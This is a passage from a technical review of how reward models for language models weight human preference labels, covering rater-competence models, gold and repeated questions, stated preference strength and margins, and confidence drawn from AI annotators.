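A surprising choice by a good rater changes the scores a lot, while the same choice by a rater with a β of 0.3 changes them only a little. Choices by a rater who guesses at random have no effect. When β is −1, training lowers the score of whichever answer the rater chose.

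A low β also lets training infer a larger score difference from the same votes, which a low weight in the loss can't do. Suppose that only raters with a β of 0.3 have compared two answers, A and B, and 57% of them preferred A. Ordinary training would settle on a score difference of 0.3, whatever the weight of each comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model gives 57% at that difference. With β in the formula, training settles on a difference of 1, because raters with a β of 0.3 would choose A 57% of the time at that difference.

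The two models' predictions differ most on easy comparisons, where the score difference is large. A rater with a β of 0.3 and a rater who flips 34% of their labels have the same choice probabilities when the score difference is 1, but not when it is larger.

| Score difference | Right choices with β = 0.3 | Right choices with a 34% chance of flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 77% | 65% |
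| 10 | 95% | 66% |

The β model therefore suits raters who struggle to see small differences in quality, while Crowd-BT suits raters who click the wrong button or stop paying attention. Real raters probably make both kinds of error.

Crowd-BT is also less affected by labels that strongly contradict the current scores. If a rater who flips 10% of their labels chooses an answer scored 4 points lower, the model gives an 86% probability that the label is a slip, and the label's pull on the scores is only 0.12, compared with 0.98 in the ordinary model. This helps when the scores are right, but when they are wrong, training mostly ignores the labels that could correct them.

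### Learning β from the comparisons

A single label gives little evidence of whether it is a mistake. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated that if half of the labels were flipped, even a person who knew the true scores would misjudge whether a label was flipped in 27% of cases at a score difference of 1, and in 2% at a difference of 4. A coefficient for each rater avoids this limit by pooling evidence from all of that rater's comparisons.

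*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents BoRaEM, a method that estimates the scores and the βs together, without known answers. It uses the current scores to estimate each rater's β, then uses the βs to improve the scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If all of a rater's comparisons had a score difference of 1, the best-fitting β would be log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of their choices that match the scores. This is the weight from the log-odds rule, except that p measures agreement with scores estimated from the raters' own choices.

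Estimating β takes many comparisons. If the scores were exactly right and differed by 1 in every comparison, the estimate for a rater with a true β of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.5 after 20 comparisons and 0.23 after 100. Twenty comparisons are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a β of 1 from one of 0.3.

As with scores on gold questions, it helps to move uncertain estimates toward the average. The usual formula keeps this share of a rater's distance from the average:

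share kept = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true βs across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the true βs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. An estimate of 0.3 then becomes 0.73 if it comes from 20 comparisons, and 0.47 if it comes from 100.

Raj applied this formula to real people's rating habits in PEBS, the method that cut the error in predicting PRISM participants' scores by 8.58%. For each participant, PEBS fits

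rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

and moves the slope and offset toward the crowd's averages. Without that step, the reduction in error was 7.02%. The adjusted estimates began to beat a single correction for everybody once a rater had given five ratings, while the unadjusted ones needed 20. But moving people toward the average made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it changes the estimates most for those who have given few ratings.

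The slope in PEBS resembles β, but it describes how widely a person spreads their scores, and a careless person can use the whole scale. Most of the improvement came from correcting the offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. The offset cancels out when one person compares two answers, so PEBS provides little evidence for weighting comparisons by competence.

Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and train new language models. One model's accuracy on comparisons by people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points, and another's rose by 12.9. Relabelling also replaces people's noisy choices with a reward model's cleaner ones, which may explain much of these large gains.

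### Tests with real and simulated raters

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of comparisons by real crowd workers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two people looked older in photographs. In the other, 624 workers made about 12,000 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read. The true ages and reading levels were known, so the results could be scored against them. The table shows how many pairs each method put in the right order.

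| Method | Photographs | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

These gains are small. The photograph data had little room for improvement from weighting, because its creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps. The results don't favour either model of competence, although BoRaEM was faster, taking 7 seconds on the photographs compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

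The researchers then added simulated spammers to the photograph data until they made up 44% of the crowd. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave reversed answers. BoRaEM and its close relatives held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate. In a test with only simulated workers, with βs spread evenly from −1 to 1, methods that ignored competence did badly even with 100,000 comparisons, because half of such a crowd tends to prefer the worse item and more data only adds contradictions.

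Competence estimates therefore seem most valuable as protection against bad workers. They may add very little when the crowd has already passed some screening.

BoRaEM gives each photograph or passage its own score, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes scores with a neural network. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network together with a β for each rater. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from comparisons of a simulated robot's movements, and all of its raters were simulated too. Two other recent methods, RE-PO and RGPO, use estimates of rater reliability to train language models.

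In the main tests, four raters judged separate sets of movements. Three followed the true reward and the fourth reversed it. On a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when training on the true reward and almost 0% when weighting the raters equally. When the fourth rater guessed at random instead, every method learned the task and the differences between them shrank. Random guessing is closer to ordinary human carelessness, so the result with a reversed rater probably overstates what a developer would gain.

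A rater who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. On a walking task with 500 comparisons and five raters, two of them reliable, the robot scored 263 when the other three guessed. It scored 533 when one of those three reversed the true preference instead, because the method learned to invert that rater's choices.

On the walking task, Hosseini and colleagues also compared their method, TriTrust-PBRL, with a flip model like Crowd-BT's. TriTrust-PBRL scored about 950 and the flip model about 850. But both models could describe the simulated raters perfectly, because the raters' βs of 1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to q values of 100%, 50% and 0%. The difference in scores probably comes from the training procedure. Without an extra step that further reduces the influence of raters with a β near zero, TriTrust-PBRL levelled off at about 550.

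### Why the scores can come out backwards

Suppose three raters prefer A and a fourth prefers B. A could be better and the fourth rater could consistently pick the worse option, or B could be better and the other three could be the ones who do. More comparisons by the same people won't show which is true, because the β model depends only on β multiplied by the score difference. Changing the sign of every β and every score leaves that product, and therefore the fit to the data, unchanged. Crowd-BT has the same problem, since replacing every q with 1 − q and reversing the scores changes none of its probabilities.

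The solution a computer finds depends on where training starts. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each of three crowds and counted how often the scores came out the right way round.

| Crowd | Starting from equal scores | Starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

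When all scores start equal and all raters start equally trusted, every rater has the same influence on the first training step, so the majority sets the direction. Later steps raise the trust of raters who agree with that direction. If the scores instead start large and random, they favor an arbitrary direction before training has used any labels, and the same feedback loop can lock that direction in.

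In further simulations with ten raters, starting from equal scores gave the right direction about 99% of the time if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Guessers didn't affect which group was larger, but many of them could make the result less certain when the two groups were close in size. Getting the direction alone right therefore doesn't quite require most raters to be reliable.

A few gold questions would establish which end of the scale is good, which is the only thing missing. A developer can also forbid negative βs. This constraint discards the information from people who consistently reverse their answers, but they must be rare among paid raters, so the constraint seems the safer choice.

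Gold questions can also help resolve an ambiguity of scale. Doubling every β and halving every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the raters' relative competence. Careless raters judging answers of very different quality produce the same data as careful raters judging answers of similar quality.

### Competence, conformity and taste

Fixing the direction doesn't help if most raters make the same mistake on some comparisons. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often put too much weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. The paper attributes this largely to unreliable feedback, since raters may lack the knowledge or time to check the answers.

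Shared mistakes of this kind cause the same failure as in the example of the young starlings and the Dawid–Skene algorithm. If one rater in ten checks facts and the other nine prefer longer answers with subtle errors, the scores will match the preferences of the nine. The model then estimates that the fact-checker is unreliable and gives her less weight on every comparison, including those where only she is right.

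Raters may also disagree without anyone being mistaken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disputes and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per dispute.

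| Likely cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disputes over how a model should refuse a request were also common in MultiPref. The researchers had to infer the causes of disagreement from the text, and subtle errors are easy to overlook, so the last row may be an underestimate. Even so, differences in taste and interpretation clearly account for much of the disagreement that a competence model would treat as noise.

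The resulting error can be large. If 70% of raters prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time, then 66% of all choices favour the detailed answer. Equal weighting gives the detailed answer a lead of 0.66 points, which correctly predicts that share. The β model can fit the data better by giving the minority a β of −1, which raises the lead to 2.20 points and predicts that a trusted rater will choose the detailed answer 90% of the time. Forbidding negative βs sets the minority's β to zero and gives the same lead. Either way, the reward model no longer reflects the preference of the 30% who like short answers, even though they are as competent as the majority.

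*Relatively Rational*, which describes another method for estimating raters' βs, explicitly assumes that the raters share the same underlying preferences. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's choices could override a valid minority view. I think a developer should not use a single agreement-based β for both factual questions and matters of style.

### Gold questions and repeated questions

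Gold questions let us judge raters by their track record instead of their agreement with other raters, but they are harder to write for preferences than for photographs of birds. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold questions need nearly certain answers and should look like the ordinary questions. To find candidates, they picked the comparisons on which an existing reward model's probabilities were furthest from 50%. In the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities, the model's choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets.

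A later experiment used 90 real annotators. Some of the gold questions were comparisons chosen in this way, and others were instructions to select a particular option. Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the realistic gold questions, which were harder to spot.

Questions whose answers are certain are easy, though. At a score difference of 10, a rater with a β of 0.3 is right 95% of the time, so they have a 38% chance of a perfect score on 20 such questions. Easy gold questions still help identify people who click at random, but they can't show who is good at difficult comparisons.

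A reward model's confident choice isn't an independent answer either. If the model learned from people who favour long answers, its gold questions may penalize raters who don't. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidate questions, and the results can't count as a track record without this step. Filtering is most feasible for questions about facts, mathematics or code, because an expert can check those answers but can't check a choice between two styles of poem.

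Another option is to show people the same comparison twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with checks by an expert. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The chances of agreement are

with an expert: 1/2 + c × η / 2

with the rater's own earlier choice: 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η / 2

Here c measures how strongly the expert and attentive raters lean the same way, and δ allows for attentive raters who change their minds. On a close comparison, where the expert and attentive raters each have a 70% chance of preferring A, c is only 0.16. A rater who pays attention 90% of the time then agrees with the expert on 57% of such comparisons, and one who pays attention 60% of the time agrees on 55%. If δ is 0.1, the same two raters repeat their own choices 90% and 77% of the time, so repeated questions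 separate them much better than agreement with the expert does. For three of the four preference datasets examined, even an ideal expert-based test would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater.

Repeated questions are also fairer to raters with unusual tastes, who can be perfectly consistent. Consistency measures attention and the stability of a rater's views, but it doesn't show whether those views are correct, since someone who always picks the longer answer can be just as consistent.

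Real raters are often inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated nearly identical material twice on a scale from 0 to 100. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs.

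Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering by consistency would make a model trained on these ratings more cautious. Nobody has shown whether that would be an improvement. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

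### Competence by subject and separate reward models

A single β also hides differences in one person's reliability across subjects. A doctor may be an excellent judge of medical answers but a poor one of computer code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the reliability of feedback depends on both the rater and the part of the task. Their tests used simulated expertise that they specified in advance, so they did not have to estimate it, as Hosseini and colleagues explain.

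Czempin and colleagues (2025) took on the estimation problem in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*. Hosseini and colleagues describe their method as training a reward network together with a β that can vary with the situation the rater is judging:

P(rater i prefers A to B in situation s) = σ(βᵢ(s) × d)

The main version doesn't allow negative values of β. It uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose which saved version of the model to keep. That set gives some protection against mistakes that most raters share, as long as it contains examples of those mistakes.

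Varying β by subject leaves fewer comparisons for each estimate, the same trade-off that Zheng and Zhang found with their language models. Agreement between raters is also the least reliable measure of competence in subjects where few raters are experts. If one doctor and nine laypeople judge answers about drug doses, the doctor may get her lowest β in the subject she knows best if the laypeople disagree with her. When weights vary by subject, gold questions are therefore most important in specialist subjects.

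When raters disagree because their tastes differ, a developer doesn't need to find one set of scores. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that use information about the rater to predict that person's preferences, or those of a group. *PrefMoE* trains several reward models on comparisons of robot movements and learns how to combine them for each movement. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, reflecting how differently people might judge it. This model was better at telling disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. It scored 0.16 higher on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

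These models can preserve a minority taste that a single β would suppress, but they can also preserve a shared misconception, because a group that believes a false claim has consistent preferences too. They also need enough data from each group, and it isn't obvious how to form the groups. When Raj compared PRISM participants' rating habits with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, the only clear link was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

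## Reward models trained on how strongly raters say they prefer

Developers of reward models seldom ask raters how sure they are of a choice. They more often ask for *preference strength*, meaning how much better the chosen answer is, and Meta alone has collected such ratings on over a million comparisons. Strength is different from confidence, but because so many strength ratings exist, they are the closest thing to a large-scale test of weighting feedback by what raters say about their own judgements.

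### How strength differs from confidence

Suppose two answers give the same good recipe, but answer B contains a spelling mistake. A rater can be certain that A is better and still call the difference slight. Now suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and one dose would be dangerous. A rater who half remembers the right dose leans toward A. She knows that one answer is much better, but she isn't sure which. Weighting by confidence would give the recipe judgement more influence, while weighting by strength could give the drug judgement more.

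The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this difference, because its probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that when raters disagree about a pair, the model can only shrink the gap. They give each answer a spread as well as an average score:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(gap between average scores / combined spread)

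Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The table applies the formula to invented numbers for the two examples.

| Judgement | Gap | Combined spread | Chance of preferring A | Gap that Bradley–Terry needs for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that A is slightly better | 0.25 | 0.1 | 99.4% | 5.1 |
| Unsure whether A is much better | 2.5 | 10 | 60% | 0.4 |

The Bradley–Terry gaps are in the wrong order, with the spelling mistake looking like a huge difference and the dangerous dose like a small one. Raters' choices alone can't correct this, because multiplying every gap and every spread by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels for each answer, one for whether its quality clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

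Rating scales can also blur the distinction between confidence and strength of preference. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters to call their chosen answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". Someone certain of a tiny difference and someone unsure about a large one could both choose the last option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left out both "unsure" and "equally good" so that raters would look harder for small differences. Unsure raters still had to choose an answer and say how strongly they preferred it, unless both answers were too bad to compare.

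### Margins and multipliers

Meta put the strength rating inside the usual loss, as a margin m that the chosen answer's lead has to exceed:

margin loss = −log σ(lead − m)

The lead is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score, and σ turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, from strongest to weakest. If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with the margin of 1 for "slightly better", and 2.13 with the margin of 3 for "significantly better".

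Wang and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, moved the rating outside the logarithm and used it as a multiplier:

scaled loss = −m × log σ(lead)

For the same lead of 1 point, the loss is 0.31 for a "slightly better" rating (m = 1) and 0.94 for a "much better" rating (m = 3), so m acts as an ordinary weight on the comparison.

The two losses have different effects when the preferred answer already scores much higher and when the label contradicts the scores. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores in one comparison with the strongest rating.

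| Chosen answer's lead | No strength rating | Margin of 3 | Multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 point ahead | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5 points behind | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's even when it is already large, while the multiplier mostly leaves a large gap alone. But if a rater carelessly marks the worse answer "much better", the multiplier triples the harm that label does, whereas the margin loss's gradient on the score gap can't exceed 1.

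Margins also exaggerate differences. If 73% of raters prefer A and everyone calls their own choice slightly better, training with the ordinary loss gives A a lead of 1 point, which correctly predicts that 73% prefer it. With a margin of 1, the lead grows to 1.65 points, which predicts 84%. Meta saw something similar in its models. Their scores split into two extreme groups, and larger margins made the split stronger. Meta warned that reinforcement learning might be sensitive to this change in the scores.

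Multiplying each vote by its stated strength can reverse a majority. Suppose 60% of raters find B slightly better, 40% find A much better, and "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". A's supporters then have twice the total weight, and A gets the higher score. That may be the right result if the minority really cares more, but it is wrong if the minority just uses stronger words.

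### What the two losses gained

Meta tested the margin on its helpfulness reward model. The table shows, for each strength rating, how often the model scored the answer raters chose higher than the other answer.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins (1 to 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
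| Large margins (3 to 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. Accuracy varied far more with the strength of the preference than with the margin used. Even without a margin, the model matched 79% of the strongest preferences but only slightly more than half of the weakest, so the ratings do contain information about which choices are predictable. A model trained on choices alone had apparently already learned most of that information.

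Meta later dropped the margin because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta still filtered out pairs with similar answers, which is like giving them a weight of zero.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The scaled loss scored highest both times, by about a point. They also trained language models directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of about 3 points each, so the choice of loss made no visible difference.

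This experiment tested the average strength reported by several people who nearly always agreed on the better answer, rather than the strength reported by a single rater. Three to five people rated most pairs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three ratings spanned more than two points, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. Three ratings that disagree on the better answer can pass the first check only if they are a mixture of −1s and 1s, and any such mixture rounds to zero. So for nearly every pair that remained, three people had chosen the same answer.

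The raw ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering raised agreement to 0.878, but much of the increase is automatic because the method keeps the most similar ratings and discards the rest.

### Learning what "much better" means

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls margins such as 3, 2 and 1 ad hoc, because they don't follow from any model of how people pick a rating. The paper also describes a method that treats strength of preference as confidence. It trains the model as though a "significantly better" label had a 95% chance of being right and the weakest label a 65% chance. A label based on a spelling mistake therefore gets the same probability as one based on a half-remembered dose whenever the raters tick the same box.

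Afsharrad and colleagues instead have their model learn from the data how large a score gap has to be before raters move from "slightly better" to "better", and from there to the next rating. On new comparisons, its predicted rating was within one step of the actual one about 85% of the time. Researchers no longer have to guess the margins, but these thresholds are the same for every rater, so the model still treats someone who uses strong words freely as someone who sees large differences.

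Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep strength and uncertainty as separate quantities. In one version of their loss, the rating sets the margin and each prompt has its own uncertainty scale q:

loss = −log σ((lead − margin) / q)

With a lead of 1, a margin of 3 and q = 1, the loss is 2.13 and the pull is 0.88, as before. If the prompt is vague and q is 2, the loss falls to 1.31 and the pull to 0.37. The rater's "much better" still sets the margin at 3 points, but training pushes the lead up less strongly.

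A small network learns q from how well preliminary models fit the comparisons; raters don't supply it. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that q may reflect those models' errors as well as real uncertainty. They also prove that a single comparison can't determine the scale for its prompt, so the network has to share information across prompts. On two sets of test prompts, a version of the method beat ordinary DPO 68% and 65% of the time, as judged by a reward model. That version also corrects for answer length, so these win rates don't show how much the uncertainty scale contributed.

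### ResponseRank: comparing each rater's judgements with their own

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with the problem of strong words by never comparing one person's with another's. Their method works in four steps:

1. Put comparisons into groups within which the strength signal means roughly the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one rater.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.
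3. Add an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero to the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its leads follow the ranking.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Suppose a rater has a clear preference in one comparison and a slight preference in another. If the reward model's leads for her chosen answers are a and b, the probability of her ranking is

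P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1) × eᵇ / (eᵇ + 1)

Each 1 stands for the imaginary comparison, since e⁰ = 1. If the clear preference has a lead of 2 and the slight one a lead of 1, the probability is 49% and the loss is 0.72. If the leads are swapped, the probability is 22% and the loss is 1.53. In that case, training raises the lead in the clear comparison and lowers it in the slight one. The ordinary loss totals 0.44 either way, because the model scores the right answer higher in both comparisons and it doesn't matter which has the larger lead.

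A comparison that is alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If a rater calls every preference "clear", there are no differences in strength to rank, so all their comparisons get this ordinary loss, whereas the scaled loss would give that rater extra influence. The method therefore removes one motive for exaggeration without the special payments that crowdsourcing researchers have designed, though it can't recover the strength of a rater's preferences if they always tick the same box.

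Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices, using simulated response times as the strength signal, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The simulated raters belonged to five groups that worked at different speeds. In one version of the test, with 50 training comparisons, the models predicted new choices with these accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
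|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no strength signal | 76.9% |
| ResponseRank within groups | 80.8% |
| ResponseRank with everyone in one group | 71.0% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled response times | 67.3% |

Comparing response times directly between fast and slow workers gave worse results than ignoring the times. Shuffling the times, which removed their connection to the choices, gave the worst results, so the gain in the second row came from the information in the times and not from the new loss function.

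### Stated strength against agreement

The harder experiment used real ratings from MultiPref, where four people judged each pair and marked their preferences as clear or slight. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, as if only one person had rated it, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The scores are from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the earlier benchmark.

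| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Stated strength, ranked within each rater | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |
| Response time, ranked within each rater and text length | 47.2 |
| Random strengths | 47.7 |

Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Stated strengths did much better than random ones, so raters' words do contain information. But raters said "slight" more often than "clear", and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different rating. Those comparisons got the ordinary loss, so a bad ranking could not harm them, which explains part of the advantage over random strengths.

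On new MultiPref pairs, the model trained on stated strength reached 73.9% accuracy, which was no better than the 74.2% that the Bradley–Terry model reached after two passes through the training data. Stated strength seemed to help when compared with the Bradley–Terry model after three passes, but that model had begun to overfit and scored 70.9%.

Response times did no better than random numbers. Raters in MultiPref also had to give reasons and score several qualities of each answer, so their response times included much more than the time they spent deciding which answer they preferred.

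Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped, but the agreement score itself depends partly on how strongly raters said they preferred an answer. Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted the votes for the other answer, and divided by four. Four slight preferences for A therefore give 0.5, the same score as two clear preferences and one slight preference for A against one slight preference for B. The score describes a pair of answers, so it doesn't measure any rater's reliability.

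When the method used agreement between raters, it matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so it took 2.8 times as many judgements in total. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to collect single judgements on more pairs.

How a developer uses agreement also matters. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned the agreement scores into target probabilities for the ordinary loss, the gain was only 0.5 points and not significant. Training on rankings made better use of the scores but was sensitive to errors in them. When the researchers shuffled half of the scores, long rankings did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, while rankings of two comparisons degraded much less.

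### Raters who defended choices they had not made

A strength rating is useful only if people know something about their own preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

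Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none of their four. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Not every missed swap was a change of mind. The written reason fitted the answer the person had originally chosen in 69 cases, fitted the substitute in 42, and was too vague to match either in 71. The page showed only one answer, without the label A or B, so noticing a swap depended on memory as well as on knowing one's preferences. Some people may have noticed and not bothered to object.

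Wu did not ask people how confident they were or how strongly they preferred their choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether confident raters notice more swaps than unsure ones, which a developer would need to know before weighting feedback by either rating. It does give a reason to collect strength or confidence together with the choice, while both answers are on the screen, because a rating collected later may describe whatever the rater is looking at then.

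### Should close comparisons count for less?

Wu also trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps between reward scores or the 30% with the largest gaps. The models lost nearly all of what they had learned when the smallest-gap pairs were reversed, but kept most of it when the largest-gap pairs were. For the smaller model, the first change altered 40% of its preferences on test pairs and the second altered 23%.

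This result is surprising because reversing labels changes the estimated lead less when the true lead is small. If A's true lead is 0.2 points, raters choose it 55% of the time, and reversing every label moves the estimated lead only to −0.2. If the true lead is 3 points, reversal moves it to −3. Wu suggests that close calls provide most of what a reward model learns from. This fits correct labels, since a pair with no lead has a pull of 0.5 and a pair with a lead of 3 has a pull of only 0.05. But a *reversed* label on the pair with a lead of 3 has a pull of 0.95, so it ought to do more harm than one on a close pair. The result held for two quite different models, but it needs a better explanation before anyone bases a weighting rule on it.

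If it is right, it supports two opposite policies. Wrong labels do the most harm on close comparisons, which is a reason to give those comparisons less weight, but the reward model may also learn the most from correct labels on them, which is a reason to keep them. The scaled loss and Meta's filter both follow the first policy. Ordinary disagreement about close pairs doesn't require reducing their weight, because the Bradley–Terry model already predicts that raters will split almost evenly when two answers are nearly equal. Less weight makes sense when the labels are less reliable than the model predicts, for instance because raters were rushing or didn't understand the answers.

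A label's weight should depend on how likely it is to be right, and strength of preference is a poor substitute for that. The rater who spotted the spelling mistake made a close comparison that deserves full weight, while the rater who half remembered the dose made a judgment that may deserve little, however large she says the difference is. A scale that combines "negligibly better" with "unsure" gives both the same weight or gives more to the second. Two short questions, one about strength and one about confidence, would separate them but take more of the raters' time. Wu's comparisons can't show how well this would work, because they were classed as close by a reward model's scores rather than by what raters reported.

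### Confidence computed from an AI annotator

An AI system that labels comparisons doesn't have to report its confidence, because a developer can calculate it. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model to score answers, using human labels for 30% of a dataset. It then labelled the remaining pairs, and each got a weight of

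weight = 2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. The researchers multiplied each pair's term in the DPO loss by this weight.

In a simpler test, Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. Larger models trained on the small model's labels for these pairs did better than models trained on human labels for the whole set. A separate reward model judged this by comparing each trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. Each experiment was run only once, and the judge may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the small model. The evidence for beating human labels is therefore weaker than the evidence that dropping doubtful machine labels helps.

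The benefit fits Wu's finding that wrong labels do the most harm on close pairs, which a weak annotator is most likely to get wrong. Computed confidence also avoids the problem ResponseRank was built to solve, because a single annotator labels every pair, so a given score gap always means the same thing. But it inherits the limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, which uses one number for both strength of preference and confidence. The annotator can assign high confidence to the recipe without the spelling mistake only by scoring it as much better.

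## MultiPref: confidence and reliability compared on the same preference data

Comparing stated confidence with measured reliability requires data that show who made each judgement and how sure they were. MultiPref, the dataset behind the ResponseRank experiments on real ratings, records both. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) explains that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the dataset to predict which comparisons need a human rater and which a language model could label instead. A mixture with about 37% human labels trained a better reward model than human labels alone.

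### Confident raters who disagree

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts with relevant graduate degrees judged each pair. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the four worked independently and compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. Most papers report 227 raters, or about 184 judgements each, although Zhang and colleagues report 189.

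Raters also chose one of four confidence levels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give the totals.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely confident | 28,849 | 68.9% |
| Fairly confident | 11,283 | 27.0% |
| Not confident | 1,419 | 3.4% |
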